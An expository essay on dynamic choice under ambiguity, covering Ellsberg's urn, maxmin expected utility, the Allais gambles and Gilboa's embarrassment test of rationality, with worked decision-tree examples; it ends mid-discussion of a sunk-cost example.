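# Regret and embarrassment as reasons to revise one's preferences after inconsistent choices over time

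## How reasonable-looking preferences can lead to a dominated series of choices

Much of decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given what it wants and believes, asks which rankings of options are reasonable at a single moment. But people usually make decisions in series, and someone can choose sensibly at every step and still end up worse off than if they had made a different series of choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes a person who fully intends to save for retirement but, each time a contribution is due, prefers one more small indulgence before starting. Each indulgence costs little, but together they leave the person with an old age they never wanted.

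Philosophers and economists disagree about what an agent should learn from discovering that its preferences have led to a dominated series of choices. Some hold that preferences that lead to a plainly bad result are faulty, and that regret or embarrassment at the result is a sign of the fault. Others reply that an agent may fully acknowledge the result and feel neither, or that these feelings do not settle what is rational. An agent could also keep its preferences and plan differently.

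The saver is easy to criticise because the saver's preferences change as temptation comes near. It is harder to criticise an agent whose aims stay fixed and who only learns something along the way. The best-known example starts from an urn of coloured balls, and explaining it requires some terminology.

### Preferences, plans and trees

An agent's synchronic preferences are how the agent ranks options at a single time. An agent is diachronically inconsistent when they choose something other than what they earlier ranked best, and no change in their aims explains the choice. A person who wants to be a doctor at twenty and a potter at forty is not inconsistent in this sense, because their aims have changed.

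Theorists draw a series of decisions as a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events in the order in which they occur. A plan specifies one action at every choice point that can still be reached given the plan's earlier actions. In *Two out of three ain't bad*, the economist Siniscalchi explains how to turn a plan into a list of payoffs that an agent can rank. The list gives, for each possible state of the world, the payoff from following the plan through the tree in that state. An agent who ranks plans purely by these lists accepts what decision theorists call reduction. Some theorists drop this substantive assumption, but the calculations below depend on it.

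A course of action is dominated if another available course of action is better in every possible state of the world. Showing that a course of action is dominated is a powerful criticism because it doesn't depend on how likely each state is. The criticism can apply even when nothing is uncertain. The philosopher John Broome imagines Abraham, unable to weigh obedience to God against his son's life, setting out to sacrifice Isaac and then turning back at the foot of the mountain. Each decision might be defensible when Abraham makes it, but he would have done better to stay at home, because he has now damaged his son's trust for nothing.

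Two further properties concern how an agent moves through a decision tree. Dynamic consistency means being willing, on reaching a later choice, to do what seemed best in advance. Consequentialism, which here is not the moral doctrine of the same name, means choosing only on the basis of what can still happen, not past choices or missed outcomes. Both look like common sense, because an agent without dynamic consistency cannot count on carrying out a plan, and one without consequentialism lets payoffs that are already out of reach influence the decision.

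Agents also differ in how they expect their later selves to behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the difference with the story of Ulysses, who must sail past the sirens and would most like to hear them without being restrained and then go home. A naive chooser ignores the possibility of departing from the plan later. Naive Ulysses gives no order to tie him up, hears the song, and stays on the island for good. A sophisticated chooser predicts later choices and adapts to them, so sophisticated Ulysses has the crew tie him to the mast and puts up with the humiliation. A resolute chooser carries out the original plan. Resolute choice gives Ulysses no further option, since the song changes what he wants, and its defenders have in mind agents whose aims have not changed.

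### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are black and 60 are red or yellow in a proportion the agent does not know. The agent can bet on the colour of one ball drawn from the urn. The payoffs are in utility, which measures how much an outcome matters to the agent. The scale already accounts for the agent's attitude to risk, so an outcome with utility 5 is worth as much to the agent as an even chance of 10 or 0.

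| Bet | Black | Red | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On black | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| On red | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| On black or yellow | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| On red or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Most people choose the bet on black from the first pair and the bet on red or yellow from the second. The usual explanation, which is easy to sympathise with, is that people prefer bets with known probabilities to bets with unknown ones. This preference is called ambiguity aversion. In the first pair, the bet on black has a one third chance of winning, while the chance for red could be anything from zero to two thirds. In the second pair, the bet on red or yellow has a two thirds chance of winning, while the chance for black or yellow could be anything from one third to certainty.

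No single assignment of probabilities fits both choices. An agent who maximises expected utility (the sum of the payoffs, each multiplied by its probability) prefers black to red only if the agent's probability for black, P(black), is greater than P(red). The same agent prefers red or yellow to black or yellow only if P(red) + P(yellow) is greater than P(black) + P(yellow). Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides leaves P(red) greater than P(black), which contradicts the first requirement.

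Daniel Ellsberg, an American decision theorist, devised the urn, although in his version red is the colour with the known number. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) presented the choices as deliberate and orderly, and argued that many reasonable people have no wish to choose otherwise. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, a survey by Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), lists later studies that found the same overall pattern among students, business owners, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives. In one experiment it describes, Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson varied the share of balls of the known colour between 20 and 50 per cent, and the conflicting pair of choices was most common at 33 per cent. Ambiguity aversion shrinks substantially, but does not vanish, when people price each bet separately instead of comparing two side by side.

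The relevant axiom is the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage included in his 1954 theory of rational choice. It holds that an agent's preference between two options should not depend on states in which both give the same result. Yellow pays 0 on both bets in the first pair and 10 on both bets in the second, so the agent should ignore it. Each pair then offers the same choice between 10 on black and 10 on red. Anyone who bets on black in the first pair should therefore bet on black or yellow in the second.

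An ambiguity-averse agent can answer that the yellow column does matter, because the chances of red and yellow are each unknown but the chance of getting one or the other is known. The less likely red is, the more likely yellow must be.

### Choosing by the worst case

A precise rule can produce the usual choices. Under maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler put on a formal footing in 1989, the agent holds a whole set of probability assignments in place of a single one. The agent works out the expected utility of an option under each assignment in the set, takes the lowest figure as the value of the option, and picks the option whose value is highest. In symbols, the value of an option f is

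V(f) = min E_P[u(f)], with P ranging over the set C,

where C is the set of assignments and E_P[u(f)] is the expected utility of f under the assignment P.

For the urn, let C contain every probability assignment that gives black one third. The probability of red then ranges from zero to two thirds, and yellow has the rest. The bet on black is worth 10 × 1/3 = 3.33 under every assignment. The bet on red is worth 0, because in the worst case the urn has no red balls. The bet on black or yellow is worth 3.33, because in the worst case all sixty unknown balls are red. The bet on red or yellow is worth 6.67 under every assignment. Black is therefore preferred to red, and red or yellow is preferred to black or yellow, which matches what most people choose.

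So the agent values a bet on red as if none of the sixty balls were red, and a bet against red as if all of them were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory calls the rule arguably much too cautious, since it depends only on the lowest figure. But a less extreme set of probabilities can lead to the same pair of choices. Machina and Siniscalchi point out that any set will do if it fixes the chance of black at one third and lets the chance of red range from below one third to above it.

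### The urn as a game in two stages

The agent's single choices so far have caused no problems, but problems start when the agent learns something between choices. The example below adapts a decision tree from Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), which criticizes the view that ambiguity aversion is rational. The example sets the size of the loss at 1 and adds 1 to all their payoffs to avoid negative numbers.

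The agent first chooses between an option X and a game. X pays 11 if the ball is black or yellow and 1 if it is red, written X = (11, 1, 11) in the order black, red, yellow. If the ball is yellow, the game pays 10 and ends. Otherwise, the agent learns only that the ball is not yellow, and must then bet on black or red. A correct bet pays 10 and a wrong one pays nothing.

There are three plans, and an agent who uses maxmin expected utility with the full set of assignments values them in advance as follows.

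| Plan | Black | Red | Yellow | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take X | 11 | 1 | 11 | 4.33 |
| Enter and bet on red | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |
| Enter and bet on black | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.33 |

The worst case for X is that all sixty unknown balls are red, which gives 11 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 4.33. Entering and betting on red is equivalent to Ellsberg's bet on red or yellow, and entering and betting on black to his bet on black or yellow, so these plans have the same values as those bets. The best plan is to enter and bet on red. A naive agent assumes they will follow this plan, so they turn down X and enter.

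Suppose the ball is not yellow. The agent updates every probability assignment in the set by the rule for conditional probability, dividing the probability of black by the probability that the ball is not yellow. If the urn has no red balls, black is certain. If all sixty unknown balls are red, the chance of black stays at one third and the chance of red is two thirds. The chance of black therefore lies between one third and one, and the chance of red between zero and two thirds. In the worst case, a bet on black is worth 3.33 and a bet on red is worth 0, so the agent bets on black.

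The agent has entered the game and will bet on black whenever a bet comes up, which gives the payoffs (10, 0, 10). X would have given (11, 1, 11), so the agent is 1 worse off whatever the colour of the ball, even if it is yellow and no bet takes place. The agent's aims never changed, and the news that the ball was not yellow was accurate.

The switch happens because the news makes an unambiguous bet ambiguous. Beforehand, the bet on red or yellow had a known chance of two thirds. Once yellow is ruled out, the bet wins only on red, and the agent does not know the chance of red.

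The same result follows from a much milder set of assignments than the extreme one. Suppose the agent is sure that the urn has between 20 and 40 red balls. In advance, X is worth 6.56 and the plan to enter and bet on red is worth 6.67, so the agent enters. After the news, black is worth at least 10 × 30/70 = 4.29 and red at least 10 × 20/50 = 4.00, so the agent switches to black as before. The milder set does reduce the largest loss that a naive agent can incur. With the full set, a naive agent would enter even if X were better than the final result by up to 3.33 for every colour. With 20 to 40 red balls, the limit is 1.11.

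An agent with a single probability assignment avoids a dominated series of choices in this tree. Let q be the agent's probability of red. Taking X is worth 11 − 10q, and entering to bet on red is worth 6.67, so entering is attractive only if q is above 0.43. An agent with q that high also considers red more likely than black, and still does after learning that the ball is not yellow, so the agent bets on red as planned.

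Not every broken plan ends in a dominated result. Machina and Siniscalchi discuss a similar tree in which the alternative to the game is an even chance of the prize. If the prize has utility 1, the agent values that alternative at 0.50 in advance, the plan it would like to carry out at 0.67, and the plan it would really carry out at 0.33. A naive agent again ends up with something it ranked below the alternative at the start. But it has not done worse in every state, since the even chance might have yielded nothing. The loss in the tree with X, by contrast, does not depend on anyone's probabilities.

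### Where the conflict comes from

Maxmin gives exact numbers, but the conflict arises without it. Suppose the game has two versions, one that pays 10 if the ball is yellow and one that pays 0. An agent with Ellsberg's preferences plans to bet on red in the version that pays 10 and on black in the version that pays 0. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, both versions offer the same choice between 10 on black and 10 on red, with the same information. A consequentialist agent must then rank the two bets the same way in both versions, so in at least one of them it no longer prefers the bet it planned to make. Al-Najjar and Weinstein give an argument of this form for any ambiguity-averse agent whose later preferences depend only on the facts learned and the outcomes still possible.

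Siniscalchi traces the conflict to the sure-thing principle. Savage's rule derives preferences after news from preferences before it. To compare two options given that the ball is not yellow, we suppose that both pay the same amount if it is yellow and see which the agent prefers before the news. The rule gives a definite answer only if the choice of amount doesn't affect the preference, which the sure-thing principle guarantees. Ellsberg's agent violates this principle, because she prefers black if both options pay 0 on yellow but red if both pay 10. Consequentialism and dynamic consistency together are equivalent to Savage's rule and the sure-thing principle together. A theorist who wants to allow every kind of attitude to ambiguity must therefore relax consequentialism or dynamic consistency, hence the phrase "two out of three" in the title of Siniscalchi's paper.

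Hardly anyone defends the naive agent's choices. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think it is indisputably not rational to end up with (10, 0, 10) when (11, 1, 11) was available, and Siniscalchi agrees, though he wrote his paper against theirs. Al-Najjar and Weinstein treat the loss as evidence against the preferences. They argue that choices that looked harmless one at a time turn out to have absurd consequences, and that a reasonable agent who sees this should stop making them. Siniscalchi instead blames naivety, which he regards as a form of bounded rationality. An agent with the same preferences can avoid the loss by foreseeing the switch and taking X, or by entering and betting on red as planned.

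There may also be no fault in either the preferences or the planning. The agent picked the best plan at the start and the best bet at the end, by standards the agent accepted both times, and perhaps nobody is entitled to demand more.

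## Regret and embarrassment as a test of rational choice

If an agent's own standards determine what counts as a mistake, an obvious way to look for one is to show the agent what they have done and see how they react. Something like this happened to Savage, who introduced the sure-thing principle. In May 1952 he presented a draft of his axioms at a conference on risk in Paris. During a lunch break, the French economist Maurice Allais asked him to choose one gamble from each of two pairs, and Savage's answers violated his own principle. After thinking it over, he changed one of his choices.

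### The Allais gambles

According to Mongin's history of the episode, *The Allais paradox* (2019), the printed proceedings do not mention the gambles. Allais worked on them that summer and published them in 1953, with prizes of 100 million and 500 million French francs. Savage restated them in dollars.

| Gamble | Prizes |
|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 for certain |
| 2 | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
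| 3 | 11% chance of $500,000, 89% chance of nothing |
| 4 | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 90% chance of nothing |

The first choice is between Gambles 1 and 2, and the second is between Gambles 3 and 4. Savage chose 1 and 4, as many people do. In the first pair, a chance at a very large fortune may not make up for even a small risk of losing a guaranteed fortune. In the second pair, the chances of winning are nearly the same, so the larger prize looks better.

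These choices conflict with expected utility, and ambiguity cannot explain them because every probability is known. Let u be the agent's utility for each prize, with the utility of nothing set at zero. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that u($500,000) is greater than 0.10 × u($2,500,000) + 0.89 × u($500,000), so 0.11 × u($500,000) is greater than 0.10 × u($2,500,000). Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means the opposite, that 0.11 × u($500,000) is less than 0.10 × u($2,500,000).

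Savage changed his mind after describing the gambles as a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets, each equally likely to win.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If the winning ticket is numbered 12 to 100, it makes no difference which gamble Savage chooses from either pair. He therefore considered only tickets 1 to 11, for which the two pairs are identical. In both, the choice is between keeping $500,000 and giving it up for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He found that he would rather keep the $500,000, so he still preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 but now preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. He wrote that he had corrected an error, although he still felt drawn to his first answers.

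Savage compared the error to one that a car buyer might make. The car costs $2,134.56 without a radio and $2,228.41 with one, and the difference seems small next to these totals. But the buyer then realises that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, point out that Savage never explains why the second way of looking at the purchase is right. The gambles raise the same difficulty, because one ticket in a hundred seems unimportant when it reduces the chance of winning nothing from 90 to 89 per cent, but important when it reduces that chance from 1 per cent to zero.

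Dietrich and colleagues also find that reasoning accounts for only part of the change. Savage came to prefer Gamble 3 by applying the sure-thing principle, but he still had his earlier preference for Gamble 4, and no further reasoning removed it. They suggest that the earlier preference faded when he saw the two preferences side by side. Savage reported something similar about circular preferences, such as preferring f to g, g to h and h to f. Noticing them made him uncomfortable, much as finding a contradiction in his beliefs would, and at least one of the three then no longer seemed to be a preference.

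Like Savage, Allais thought carefully about the gambles, but he saw no mistake in his choices and kept to them. According to Mongin, he believed that a rational person chooses after full reflection and keeps to the choice even when an opponent argues against it, and he offered himself as an example. He answered Savage's table by arguing that a very prudent person views eleven chances of winning differently when the other 89 chances pay the same prize than when they pay nothing.

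### The criterion and its wordings

In *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (2001) say that, as a first approximation, an action or a sequence of actions is rational for a decision maker who does not regret it when confronted with an analysis of it but no additional information. A footnote allows "does not feel embarrassed by" to replace "does not regret".

They thought that definitions of rationality based only on behaviour were incomplete. Anyone can obey Savage's axioms by picking probabilities and utilities arbitrarily and then maximising expected utility, but few people would call the resulting choices rational.

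One of their examples is preferences that run in a circle, since many people regret some of their choices when they learn this about themselves. Another is framing effects, in which people choose differently when someone describes the same options in different words. Most people, they observe, are embarrassed to discover they have done this.

Because the definition covers sequences of actions, it applies to people who fail to follow their own plans. Gilboa and Schmeidler describe someone who decides on one act and then does another that she cannot bear to give up. If this surprises or embarrasses her, the mistake may lie in her original intention, or in her prediction that she would carry it out. If she had known her weakness and planned for it, she would have no reason to regret missing an option that was never really open to her. So embarrassment at a series of choices does not by itself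 show which part was wrong.

The wording changed in Gilboa's later work. *Questions in Decision Theory* (Gilboa, 2010) calls behaviour rational for a decision maker who does not wish to change it after seeing the analysis. *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa, 2014) calls behaviour irrational if the decision maker feels "uneasy or embarrassed" by it. Gilboa credits the psychologist Amos Tversky with suggesting the word "embarrassed". The 2014 paper also restricts the analysis to what the decision maker could have worked out at the time.

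Gilboa treats these wordings as versions of one definition, but they can classify the same choice differently. Someone shown Savage's table may be embarrassed that they can't answer it and still want Gambles 1 and 4. Someone who has added up a long bill wrongly will want to correct the total but need not be embarrassed. Regret concerns what has already happened, so it need not come with a wish to act differently next time. A person who keeps putting off saving for retirement may regret every delay and still not want to start this month.

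The wish to change is also the easiest of these reactions to observe. Gilboa notes that in some situations a researcher can give people the same problem before and after the analysis and compare their choices. Such a comparison would have shown Savage's reversal, but not whether he was embarrassed.

### Regretting a bet and regretting a choice

The test excludes the common regret of having lost a bet, because the loss is a new fact. Suppose the agent in the urn game bets on black and the ball turns out to be red. The agent may wish they had bet on red, but only because they now know the colour. They may also regret turning down X, which would have paid 1 more than they ended up with, whatever the colour. They could have worked this out before the draw by predicting their own later choice and comparing the payoffs, so only this second regret counts against their choices under the test.

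Economists use the word in another way in regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, and separately David Bell, proposed in 1982. In regret theory, people expect to feel regret if the option they turned down pays more than the one they took, and they allow for this when they choose. In Loomes and Sugden's version, an agent prefers f to g if

Σ p(s) × Q(u(f, s) − u(g, s)) > 0,

where p(s) is the probability of state s and u(f, s) is the utility of what f pays in that state. The function Q converts the difference between the two payoffs into regret, or into its opposite, which they call rejoicing. It is zero when the payoffs are equal, and it gives large differences more than proportional weight.

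Regret theory can explain the usual Allais choices if a separate draw decides each gamble. Someone who takes Gamble 3 and wins nothing may learn that Gamble 4 would have paid $2,500,000. The explanation fails for Savage's version, in which one ticket decides both gambles in a pair. Tickets 12 to 100 leave nothing to regret because both gambles in a pair pay the same, and tickets 1 to 11 offer the same payoffs in both pairs. An agent who follows regret theory must therefore prefer Gambles 1 and 3 or Gambles 2 and 4.

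The regret in this theory is a reaction to an outcome, and the agent treats it as one more disadvantage to weigh. A person who gives up some money to avoid this feeling may remain content with that decision after any amount of analysis. Savage had used "regret" in another sense in 1951, when he proposed the minimax regret rule. There it means the difference between an act's payoff and the highest payoff available in the same state, regardless of how anyone feels. The rule is to choose the act whose largest possible regret is smallest.

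### What the test is for

Experiments show that people break every standard axiom of choice. Theorists can respond by changing the theory to fit people's behaviour or by teaching people the theory in the hope that they will choose differently, and Gilboa proposes using the test to decide between the two. If people who break an axiom regret it once they understand the axiom, teaching it will help them by their own standards. If they are untroubled and keep choosing the same way, the theory has failed as both advice and description, and theorists should revise it to take account of what people do. Gilboa and Schmeidler add that there is less reason to build irrational behaviour into a descriptive theory, since people who learned of the theory would want to stop behaving as it predicts.

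Gilboa has taught many classes in which students showed framing effects, and none of them tried to defend their choices. He conjectures that for most people these effects are irrational and that education can make them less common. He contrasts them with imperfect play in chess, which does not embarrass most people. It is a theorem that, if the rules of chess prevent endless games, either one player has a strategy that always wins or both can guarantee at least a draw. Logic alone settles which of these is true, but no practical method of finding the answer was known when he wrote. Showing people the theorem does not improve their play, and calling them irrational would put everyone in the same category without helping anyone.

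On this view, decision theorists cannot determine by theory alone which axioms are rational. Gilboa notes that theorists often consider the ban on circular preferences more basic than the axiom that the Allais choices violate. But whether it is more basic depends on how people react, and the answer may vary with their education, profession or culture.

The proposal works only if explanation can change what people prefer. Dietrich and colleagues object that Gilboa describes no reasoning process that could bring about this change. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who argues that someone can believe that rationality requires consistent preferences and still have no way to reason themselves into having them. Savage's case does supply such a process, because he applied the sure-thing principle directly to the tickets and did not start from the belief that he ought to obey it. But he was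 only one person, and the axiom was his own, so experiments with people who have less of a stake in the theory are better evidence of how explanation affects preferences.

### Slow and stubborn choosers

The test's most awkward consequence is that someone can count as rational because they fail to understand an argument. In Gilboa's own example, two people, A and B, both make the usual Allais choices, and a theorist explains the axiom they have broken. A understands the explanation and wants to change her choice, but B doesn't understand it. The theorist concludes that A was irrational and B was rational.

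The 2001 definition may not support this conclusion. Gilboa and Schmeidler assumed a decision maker who can understand the analysis, and they considered it meaningless to ask whether bees are rational. If B can't follow the explanation, it would be more natural to say the test does not apply to him than that he passes it. In later papers, Gilboa nevertheless counts such people as rational and lists this as a weakness of the definition.

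Stubborn people are a harder case because they may fully understand the analysis. Gilboa and Schmeidler accept that someone who insists on choosing by how the options are described, "despite all our preaching", must count as rational. Their reason is that researchers agree too little about rationality to hope for a single objective definition.

A reader made the same complaint in a comment on Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship, under a review of Gilboa's 2010 paper. The reader objected that the definition makes recalcitrant people more rational than thoughtful ones. A reply, evidently by Gilboa, conceded that the notion was "admittedly odd" and might be of no use in law, but said it was meant to help discussion in decision theory. Gilboa similarly says in the 2010 paper that rationality is not a medal that universities award to clever people.

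This is a reasonable defence of the test as a guide to teaching. A lecture will not change the choices of someone who cannot follow it or does not care, and theorists predicting that person's choices should take this into account. But the defence does not help a thoughtful person decide whether to change. A has a reason to reconsider because she understands the lecture, and B's failure to understand it is not a reason against reconsidering.

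Mongin proposes a stricter test, based on his reading of Allais. On this reading, a rational person tries to bring particular choices under general rules that they are prepared to defend. Mongin suggests an experiment in which people choose between gambles and also say which rules they accept. Those who accept a rule, break it and keep breaking it count as irrational. Someone who refuses to reconsider could fail this test, whereas Allais could pass because he rejected Savage's rule and gave reasons. But the test does not deal with B, who can hardly accept or reject a rule that he does not understand.

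### Who presents the analysis, and who is watching

Savage saw his error when he looked at the gambles in a table of tickets. The original list of chances described the same gambles but had led him to the opposite choice between Gambles 3 and 4. The result of the test may therefore depend on how someone presents the analysis, which would be a problem for a test that is supposed to identify framing effects as irrational.

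Axioms are also open to framing. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) suggest that people will probably find a rule against circular preferences more convincing than a rule against only circles with an odd number of steps, although the first rule implies the second. They think framing is less of a problem when an adviser applies an axiom to a particular set of choices than when the adviser asks someone to accept it in general. But Savage's table applies the principle to a particular case, and its grouping of the tickets still makes one comparison stand out. Someone who sees the table without hearing Allais's answer has seen only one side's analysis.

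It may also matter who presents the analysis, since a student may give in to a professor on a point they would dispute with a friend. Gilboa acknowledges that it is unclear how to measure embarrassment and whether people's expressions of it are open to manipulation, but offers no procedure for dealing with either problem.

Embarrassment also depends on who is watching. Gilboa suggests testing whether someone minds having circular preferences by asking whether they would be embarrassed if others observed the choices, or whether a political leader would want to see them in the headlines. But a politician may dread a headline about a sensible decision that voters will misunderstand, and someone whose friends all break the same axiom may feel no embarrassment about breaking it, even though they would see a mistake if they thought about it alone. An audience can encourage someone to take an objection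 seriously, but fear of looking foolish is not evidence that the objection is right.

Asking whether the person would choose differently in private, with real money at stake, avoids some of this difficulty. The person might still change their answer to please the researcher, and it would still be important to tell them the case for keeping their original choice.

### Convincing others and being convinced

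Gilboa and colleagues divide the original idea into two standards. A decision is objectively rational if the decision maker can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the decision maker that it is wrong. They require sound arguments rather than "rhetorical ruses or personal style", and they count people as convinced only if those people can convince others in turn. This excludes embarrassment caused only by a speaker's skill. Gilboa admits that the problem of slow choosers remains, since a person who cannot follow an argument is hard to convince of an error.

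In one of Gilboa's examples, the evidence would convince any reasonable person that someone who wants only to live as long as possible should not smoke. Not smoking is therefore objectively rational for that person. In 2014, when Gilboa was writing, there was no comparable agreement about the health effects of mobile phones, so someone with the same aim could use one or avoid it, and either decision would be subjectively rational. Most decisions have to be made without proof, so Gilboa and colleagues want a standard for the cases that objective rationality does not settle.

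The formal model uses a set of probability assignments, as maxmin expected utility does. Choosing f over g is objectively rational if no assignment in the set gives g the higher expected utility. It is subjectively rational if the maxmin rule ranks f at least as high as g.

The urn game shows how much these standards can differ. Entering with a plan to bet on red has an expected utility of 6.67 under every assignment in the full set, while the expected utility of taking X ranges from 4.33 to 11. Neither option is better under every assignment, so the agent cannot prove that entering is right and nobody can prove that it is wrong. After the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the expected utility of a bet on black ranges from 3.33 to 10 and that of a bet on red from 0 to 6.67. Black is better under some assignments and red under others, so nobody can prove that betting on black is wrong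 either. But entering and then betting on black has an expected utility exactly 1 lower than that of X under every assignment. A critic could convince the agent that X was better than the two choices together without being able to show that either choice was wrong when the agent made it.

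## The case for revising the preferences

An agent in the urn game can defend each of their two choices separately, but not the result of making both. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think this result is reason enough to give up the preferences (*The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, 2009, the published version of their 2008 critique).

Al-Najjar and Weinstein judge the preferences by Gilboa and Schmeidler's embarrassment test. They restate it in a phrase they credit to the economist Peter Klibanoff, that a decision is rational if it is immune to introspection. Their example of failing the test is the conjunction fallacy. In experiments by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people often judged a narrow event to be more likely than a broader event that includes it, as if snow on Monday were more likely than snow this week. Most people recognise the mistake once someone explains it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein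 cite a later experiment by Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin that found the mistake was much less common when people could earn small sums for correct answers or talk to each other first.

Ellsberg's choices seem more stable, since Ellsberg thought that many reasonable people would keep to them after reflection. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that these people have not considered enough. They have thought about two pairs of bets, but not about what the same preferences would lead them to do if information arrived between choices. Economists mostly apply theories of ambiguity to situations where information does arrive this way, such as saving and investment, so anyone who counts the preferences as rational has to defend the choices they lead to there as well as the bets.

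The simplest consequence is that naive choice can lead to a dominated result. For any agent who has Ellsberg's preferences and later considers only what can still happen, there is some decision tree in which it does. Siniscalchi also rejects naivety, because he holds that rational preferences must at least not be cyclic or lead to strictly dominated choices.

The dispute is therefore about agents who are not naive. Such an agent might foresee the switch from red to black and work around it, or adjust their beliefs so that it never happens. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that either response has a consequence that ought to embarrass the agent too.

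### Paying to avoid information

Suppose the agent can bet on black or red straight away, and wins 10 if the ball is yellow or the colour they picked. Alternatively, they can first find out, free of charge, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, they receive 10. If it isn't, they bet on black or red for 10. The two options have the same payoffs and differ only in when the agent learns whether the ball is yellow.

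An agent who uses maxmin expected utility with the full set of assignments bets on red if they choose without learning whether the ball is yellow. This bet wins on red or yellow and is worth 6.67. If the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, they will bet on black, as in the urn game. Before the agent learns anything, getting the information is therefore equivalent to a bet on black or yellow, which is worth 3.33. A sophisticated agent predicts this and refuses the information, and would pay up to 3.33 to avoid it.

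Suppose refusing the free information costs 1. The agent pays, bets on red and receives (−1, 9, 9) for black, red and yellow. Accepting the information and then betting on red would have given (0, 10, 10), which is 1 better whatever the colour. In the earlier game the agent used foresight to avoid a dominated result, but here it leads them to pay for a bet that a different series of choices would have given them for free. Whether their course of action is dominated depends on whether that other series was available to someone who knew they would not carry it out.

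Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare the agent to a statistician who chooses not to look at some of the data. They find this behaviour especially odd in a theory of ambiguity, because the usual reason for introducing ambiguity is that people lack reliable information. One would expect such people to value information more than others do, or at least as much.

Siniscalchi answers that the refusal doesn't reveal a dislike of information, because the two options also differ in whether the agent can carry out the plan they now prefer. Choosing without learning commits the agent to red, while choosing after learning leaves the bet to an agent whose preferences will have changed. The agent gives up information to gain commitment. Siniscalchi compares this to someone who prefers an even chance of 10 or nothing to a certain 2. That person may dislike risk but accept it for a higher expected return. For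 example, someone whose utility of money is its square root is averse to risk, but the gamble gives them an expected utility of 1.58, compared with 1.41 for the certain 2.

To isolate the agent's attitude to information, we would have to let them commit to a bet whether or not they learn first. They would then be indifferent, because learning first and betting on red has the same payoffs as betting on red at once. More generally, an agent who can commit to any plan can commit to ignoring the news, so the news can't make their best plan worse.

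Siniscalchi also thinks the example is too simple, because not even an agent with a single probability assignment could use the information in it to do better. He changes it so that the information is useful. If the agent bets without learning, a bet on black still wins on black or yellow, but a bet on red now wins only on red. If the agent learns first, they choose a bet after either piece of news, so they can win on yellow whichever bet they would make otherwise.

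| Example | Choosing without learning | Learning, with commitment | Learning, without commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.67 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| Siniscalchi's version | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3.33 |

In the changed example, information is worth 3.33 to an agent who can commit. An agent who cannot commit expects to bet on black after learning that the ball is not yellow, so the information is worth nothing to them. In Siniscalchi's richer example, which has four possible states, the lack of commitment reduces the value of information but does not eliminate it.

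This shows that "information aversion" is a poor name for the behaviour, but it answers less of the criticism than it seems to. Al-Najjar and Weinstein already say that the agent avoids the information only as a means of commitment, and they object that the agent should not need one.

They allow that commitment is often sensible. A player in a game may commit to a move to influence an opponent, and a smoker may throw away cigarettes because reasoning will not remove the craving. The ambiguity-averse agent faces no opponent and no craving. On their account, the agent is protecting a plan from a way of thinking about uncertainty that the agent adopted and could drop if the agent found it unsatisfactory.

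Siniscalchi sees no useful distinction between the smoker's case and the agent's. He accepts that an agent who merely adopted a rule and then disliked its recommendation could discard it, but he is concerned with preferences that remain after the agent has had that opportunity. The preference for black after the news is then as much a fact about the agent as the craving is about the smoker, and both depend on processes in the brain. He suspects that his opponents have no separate objection to commitment and simply think that people ought to be dynamically consistent.

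That suspicion seems fair, but it applies to both sides. Siniscalchi can explain why the agent would pay to stay ignorant only by taking the conflict between the agent's earlier and later preferences as given, while Al-Najjar and Weinstein are asking whether the agent should tolerate that conflict. An agent who is still undecided learns from the exchange that someone with these preferences would pay up to 3.33 to avoid free news.

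### A bet that depends on a sunk cost

An agent who keeps to their plans has no need to avoid information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example of such an agent involves a sunk cost, meaning money that no later choice can recover.

The agent decides whether to invest 3. Investing raises the payoff if the ball is yellow from 0 to 10 and changes nothing else. The agent then learns whether the ball is yellow, and if it isn't, they bet on black or red for 10. The payoffs below are net of the investment, and the agent uses the full set of assignments.

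| Plan | Black | Red | Yellow | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invest and bet on red | −3 | 7 | 7 | 3.67 |
| Invest and bet on black | 7 | −3 | 7 | 0.33 |
| Don't invest, bet on black | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Don't invest, bet on red | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The best plan is to invest and bet on red, so the agent does both. If the investment had cost 4 instead of 3, this plan would have been worth only 2.67, and the agent would have declined to invest and then bet on black. The switch costs 3.33.

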